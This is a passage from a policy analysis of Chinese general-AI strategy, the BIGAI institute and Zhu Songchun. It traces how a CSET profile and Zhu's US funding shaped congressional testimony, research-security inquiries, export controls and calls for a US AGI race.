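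Zhu's comparison was one of several appeals made that month by people with something to gain. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, asked for a Chinese counterpart to the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, a delegate to the national legislature, asked for a public computing platform for large models.

Less than two months later, the Politburo took up the subject. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates the key sentence of the published summary, which calls for attaching importance to general AI, building an "innovation ecosystem" and preventing risks. No earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI. Zhu's proposal may have prompted this, but the timing fits a response to ChatGPT at least as well, since several other March proposals were about large models.

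The Beijing city government followed in May with measures to promote general AI. It planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, set up a data partnership with nine initial members, and have independent bodies test models. Most of this served developers of large models, and Heide saw it as a shift toward the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind. One passage encouraged "new paths" to general AI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, which allowed for Zhu's approach. But the city government, which had helped found BIGAI, was now putting most of its effort into the method he opposed.

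National action was slower and vaguer. The industry ministry listed general AI as a funding area alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that Liu was still asking for a national-level approach to general AI in March 2024, so he evidently did not think one existed. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy, with adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Johnson regards this as the point at which applied AGI became a national benchmark. Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity pointed out in February 2026 that neither the plan nor Xi's April 2025 Politburo speech mentioned AGI.

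The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, encourages several kinds of AI, including agents and embodied systems, and then says China will explore development paths for 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence). Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is true only if the phrase from 2017 doesn't count. The plan gives Johnson better support than he had when he wrote five months earlier.

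Zhu had asked for the modern equivalent of the bomb programme, but three years later the five-year plan gave AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post that includes the Chinese original. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) went through all 30 mentions of AI and found that the emphasis was on productive use, and that "exploring" implied neither a near date nor confidence in any one method. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) described the tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". The planners did promise "extraordinary measures", according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), but for a group of technologies that also includes quantum computing. Zhu can take some comfort from the plural "paths", which suggests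 that officials have not committed themselves to large models alone.

A programme with a responsible agency, a budget and a deadline would prove Johnson right, but so far the public documents contain only an intention to explore. Secrecy could explain why no such programme appears in them, but Xi has publicly promoted openness. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) recounts that he again stressed open source and AI as a public good at the 2026 World AI Conference. It also mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. Such restrictions would show that officials had begun to treat those models as strategic assets, though these are large models, not Zhu's.

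### Money and computing power

Spending is a better guide to priorities than terminology, and most of the money in Chinese AI has gone elsewhere. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues themselves wrote that methods based on big data and heavy computing received most of the resources, in China as in the rest of the world. According to ChinaTalk's figures from early 2025, Alibaba had promised more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and had put about $1 billion into Moonshot, a developer of large models. By contrast, the industry ministry's general AI projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

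The Wuhan study offers a partial comparison for BIGAI and its partners. The city's AI Computing Center grew from 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) in 2021 to 400 in September 2024, a little over 1 per cent of the 30,000 petaflops projected for the whole city in 2025. These facilities are shared, and the simulator is one use among many. The AI centre reportedly served 300 companies. Although Wuhan has held the largest trial of Zhu's ideas, its main AI centre also hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model from the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei with a claimed 100 billion parameters.

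However, computing power is an unfair measure of BIGAI, because a laboratory committed to small data should need less of it. Alibaba's billions are also a poor measure of what the state wants, because Alibaba is a private company and the money also pays for servers it rents to customers. State finance is more relevant. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan over five years for AI, but the programme covers chips, robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as algorithms. Spending spread that widely looks more like support for a useful technology than a drive toward AGI.

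The most informative comparison would be between what Beijing and the ministries give BIGAI each year and what they spend in the city on computing and data for large models. If BIGAI's share were large, it would mean that officials agreed with Zhu's argument as well as funding his institute. A small share would fit Hannas's description of a country hedging its bets. It would not refute Johnson, who counts DeepSeek and Alibaba as part of the same national effort, but if that effort runs mainly through such companies, BIGAI is the wrong institution to study for evidence of it.

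## How the report and Zhu's case figured in US policy

American legislators paid far more attention to Zhu's career than to CSET's profile of his institute. Three policy documents are known to cite the profile. All were written within eight months of its publication, and its authors wrote two of them.

### Who cited the report

Hannas was the first to cite the report, in written testimony for a House Judiciary subcommittee that was examining Chinese theft of intellectual property. The testimony, *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (Hannas, 2023), covers BIGAI in two short paragraphs and a photograph. Hannas wrote that Zhu had received money from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and cited the report for BIGAI's planned staff of 1,000, though his footnote misdates the report to 2003. The testimony is dated 20 September 2023, but the hearing was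 postponed to 19 October, according to the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023). In his opening statement that day, Hannas said that China was pursuing "alternative paths to advanced AI" but did not name BIGAI.

That December, Hannas and Chang (2023) cited the profile twice in *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios*, their statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and AI specialists. The first citation supports their remark that Chinese research on "small data" routes to AGI had mostly escaped scrutiny, and the second supports their claim that China's top AI scientists want to give their systems Chinese values. CSET's (2023) annual report records that Chang briefed senators at the forum on China's pursuit of AGI. It features four of the more than 50 reports that CSET published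 that year but does not mention the BIGAI profile.

The third citation is the only one known to appear in a congressional letter. On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, about G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that he suspected of passing American technology to China. In a paragraph about Zhu, Gallagher wrote that CSET had labelled Zhu's return and the founding of BIGAI problematic for national security, and he repeated the profile's point that BIGAI had recruited more than 30 foreign-trained scientists, many of them from Zhu's team at UCLA. He urged Commerce to investigate the risk that restricted research might reach G42 through BIGAI.

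His evidence for that route was thin. He mentioned joint research between Zhu and a G42 subsidiary, and Zhu's long acquaintance with Eric Xing, who held a leadership post at an Abu Dhabi university alongside G42's chief executive. His list of companies for Commerce to consider for export restrictions included G42 and 13 affiliates but not BIGAI. The committee's public announcement, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), presented the letter as being about G42's Chinese connections.

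Chang and Hannas had used CSET's facts to argue for closer monitoring. Gallagher was free to draw his own conclusion from the same facts, but their expertise does not support his request for export controls.

### Watching China's research

Hannas mainly asked the House subcommittee for a National Science and Technology Analysis Center, a government body that would follow foreign research through public sources. He wanted it outside the intelligence agencies or, failing that, directly under the Director of National Intelligence. Hannas, a former CIA officer, argued that the agencies treat public sources as an aid to secret collection because that is what their budgets pay for. He also said they concentrate on current events, whereas scientific research takes years to have an effect.

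He supported the request by saying that China employs more than 100,000 professionals to track foreign science and technology, while the statement with Chang put the number of American analysts qualified to do this for China at probably fewer than 100. The shortage may well be serious, but a ratio of a thousand to one exaggerates it, because the Chinese figure covers a whole national information service that watches every country, while the American figure counts only specialists who can read Chinese. At the hearing he estimated that 95 to 98 per cent of useful information is unclassified, whereas the December statement gave 85 per cent.

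The December statement contains a better argument, which Hannas and Chang called the "calibration problem". Some of their colleagues had argued that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down for safety. Hannas and Chang replied that nobody could know how long the lead would last without knowing how fast China was moving. This argument does not assume that China is racing. American developers could take more time for testing if monitoring showed slow progress, and officials would at least have some warning if it showed fast progress.

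Hannas and Chang added that letting China gain a "first mover advantage" would be at least as dangerous as the safety problem, which tilted the argument against slowing down before anyone had collected the data. The profile had also recommended "practical engagement", but that half of its advice nearly disappeared. An appendix to Hannas's testimony said that the authors favoured collaboration, but most of its proposals aimed to stop unwanted transfers of technology. They included barring federal grants to members of certain foreign recruitment programmes and extending the law on foreign agents to cover them. The appendix also proposed a clear path to permanent residence for foreign researchers, reasoning that the United States gains when they stay.

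The proposed centre made little progress in these years. CSET staff had suggested it in September 2020, and by late 2023 Senator Michael Bennet had introduced legislation containing a similar idea. Hannas and Chang reported that House and Senate committees liked the concept but could not agree on who should own it.

CSET continued to make its case to the executive branch. The Washington Times (2025) reported that CSET analysts had briefed top US officials on Chinese work toward AGI by routes other than large models, including brain-computer interfaces and the trial in Wuhan. The article does not mention BIGAI, although Zhu is chief scientist of an institute that takes part in the Wuhan work. Hannas told the newspaper that 30 to 40 per cent of the Chinese government's spending on AGI might go to alternatives to large models. He based this estimate on a count of items in official funding plans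 and said that nobody knows the real amounts. Such a count gives a small grant for brain-inspired research the same weight as an enormous computing project, so the true share of the money could be much lower.

Hannas and colleagues had gone beyond monitoring in their January 2025 report on Chinese criticism of language models, where they recommended that the US government support other approaches to general AI as insurance in case language models fell short. American companies were already spending heavily on language models, so public money could do more good in neglected areas. Language models have progressed since then, which makes the recommendation look less urgent. But a few well-chosen projects on learning from small amounts of data would still cost little compared with what companies spend on computing, and could be useful even if language models reach AGI first.

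### Restricting research ties

A separate line of policy began with a Newsweek article, *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* (Tatlow, 2023), which reported that the federal government had awarded at least $30 million in grants for research led by Zhu. Didi Kirsten Tatlow wrote that Pentagon funding had continued while Zhu set up an institute near Wuhan, took a post at a Beijing university devoted mainly to military research, and joined a Chinese state programme that recruits scientists working abroad. Tatlow knew CSET's work well, having edited a 2021 book with Hannas on China's acquisition of foreign technology, but that does not show that the BIGAI profile prompted her investigation.

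On 17 January 2024 the Republican leaders of two House committees opened an inquiry. The announcement by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) credits Newsweek for its facts and does not cite CSET, although Gallagher had cited the profile two weeks earlier. It highlights two grants totaling $1.2 million that the Office of Naval Research awarded in 2021, the year after Zhu left, to a project he had once led. The chairs asked UCLA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation for documents. *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that they also wanted details of any researchers connected with UCLA or funded by the two agencies who now lived in China or had ties to the Communist Party.

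The $30 million funded projects with many participants over Zhu's whole American career, so it was neither his personal income nor a subsidy to BIGAI, which was founded in 2020. The 2021 grants, about 4 per cent of the total, are harder to defend. They may have supported colleagues who stayed in California, but a funder should know when the scientist who built a project has left to run a laboratory for a rival government.

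The lawmakers said that Zhu had joined the Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of the Chinese recruitment programmes, in 2010. McKenzie dates the growth of congressional concern about such programmes to 2019. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred agencies from funding participants in "malign" programmes, but only from August 2024, so Zhu joined long before the rule that would now disqualify him took effect. In their announcement, the committees did not accuse him of breaking the law or say whether he had disclosed his membership, which would best show whether the failure was his or the agencies'.

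The Pentagon had already told Newsweek that international collaboration had advantages, including recruiting top minds from China and elsewhere, and that its programmes required comprehensive disclosure. NSF had told the magazine that it learned of the risks in Zhu's foreign affiliations only toward the end of his funding. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about the inquiry, NSF's head of research security said the foundation could now detect undisclosed membership in talent plans. The Pentagon declined to answer, and UCLA did not respond. The newspaper also quoted CSET's profile at length, including Zhu's complaint that China kept "chasing the basketball all over the court" by following foreign fashions in research.

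Others quickly used the case to argue for reform. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Is US Funding Research to Help China* (2024) called the government's process for vetting research broken. Hannas was more restrained in a comment to Newsweek that CSET reproduces. He said that China takes what it needs from abroad to fill gaps in its own research, but that the United States does not embargo basic science in any field.

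No penalty or repayment is known to have resulted from the inquiry. The Select Committee later examined research ties on a much larger scale. In September 2024, its majority staff and that of the House education committee published *CCP on the Quad* (2024), which counted more than 8,800 Pentagon-funded papers with a co-author at a Chinese institution, including more than 2,000 with co-authors in China's defence research system. This investigation led Georgia Tech to decide to close its joint institute in Shenzhen and the University of California, Berkeley, to begin withdrawing from another.

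A year later, the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) gave another count, of more than 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, about 800 of them involving Chinese defence bodies. The projects had received more than $2.5 billion in funding, a figure that does not measure what China gained from the work. The announcement does not mention Zhu or BIGAI, but one of its criticisms, that the Pentagon did not monitor grants after awarding them, fits his case closely. In *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, an Associated Press story carried by Arab News, investigators said they wanted to end ties with China's military research base, but not all collaboration with China.

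FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, reported in March that John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman of the Select Committee, had written to NSF about universities receiving federal money to improve research security. He said that several of them, including the University of Washington, might have broken their contracts.

Unlike Zhu, most of the Chinese AI researchers tracked in a Carnegie Endowment study stayed in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a random sample of papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, to identify 100 authors who had taken their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

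A sample of 100 is small, but even with a generous margin of error, a large majority stayed. The count only partly addresses the committees' concerns, because a scientist can share sensitive work without moving, and a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang also found signs that fewer talented Chinese researchers were coming to the United States.

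Their findings bear most directly on the harm that restrictions could do. Checking for conflicts of interest, or following a grant when its leader emigrates, puts little burden on the 87 researchers. General suspicion of Chinese scientists is a heavier burden. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. If such treatment persuaded even a dozen of the 87 to leave for China, the country would gain more researchers from this group than it did in the six years of the study.

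Stricter rules would also have done little to stop BIGAI, because the training, reputation and contacts Zhu took home did not depend on the last $1.2 million in funding. A ban on funding members of talent plans might have forced him to choose between the two countries earlier, but nobody can say which he would have chosen.

Export controls restrict an institute more directly. American suppliers need a licence to provide certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added BAAI, the older institute with the similar name, in March 2025, but there is no known listing of BIGAI. A listing would probably hurt BIGAI less than a developer of large models, since Zhu's method is supposed to need less computing power. It would also discourage the scientific contact that Chang and Hannas wanted to use for talks on safety.

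### Racing to build AGI first

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further in November 2024, when the first recommendation in its annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, a reference to the American atomic bomb project. According to eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, the commissioners also proposed multi-year government contracts for leading AI companies and a defence rating that would make AI projects a national priority.

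One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. If his search was accurate, the Commission did not base its case on BIGAI or any other Chinese AGI project. That is odd, because a state-backed laboratory with AGI as its declared mission would have been an obvious example. But BIGAI rejects large models, so its work gives Congress little reason to fund the companies that make them.

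Lovely also pointed to technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These suggest careless editing more than they weaken the argument about China. His stronger point was about China's 2017 AI plan, which set a target of a trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030. He converted this to about $190 billion and called it only slightly more optimistic than a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market. At 2024 exchange rates, the target was closer to $140 billion. This strengthens his point, because a government that expected AGI by 2030 would be unlikely to plan for a smaller industry than market analysts predicted. However, a 2017 target is weaker evidence of what officials wanted by 2024, and Lovely avoided claiming that China was definitely not racing.

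Like CSET's longer 2023 study, Lovely brought up the "missile gap", the mistaken Cold War belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. Intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. CSET had drawn a lesson about monitoring from the episode, while Lovely used it to warn that the Commission's claims could start a real race.

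Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Two other commissioners came closest to answering in February 2025, after DeepSeek's success, when they spoke to Axios for *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

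Kuiken's point about timing was reasonable, since a large programme takes years to produce results and proof of a Chinese lead might come too late. But his rule would justify a race whatever China was doing, so it would not require the evidence that Hannas and Chang had made central to their advice. They wanted to know how fast China was moving so that the United States would not move faster than necessary. Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger that people might lose control of AGI. He acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His answer addresses the worry about who owns AGI, but not the concern that no owner could control it.

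The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a further difficulty in a comment that Lovely added to his article. Gwern relayed the impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had recently talked with investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project, only a quiet confidence that China could copy any breakthrough within a few years. This is one visitor's account, reported second-hand, but the question Gwern went on to ask does not depend on it. Gwern asked what Washington would do with its lead if the United States reached AGI a year or two ahead and China then began a crash programme. The possibilities Gwern suggested were sabotage, a licensing deal or simply a year of fast economic growth. Kuiken and Schriver gave Axios reasons for wanting to be first, but did not say how the United States should use the lead.
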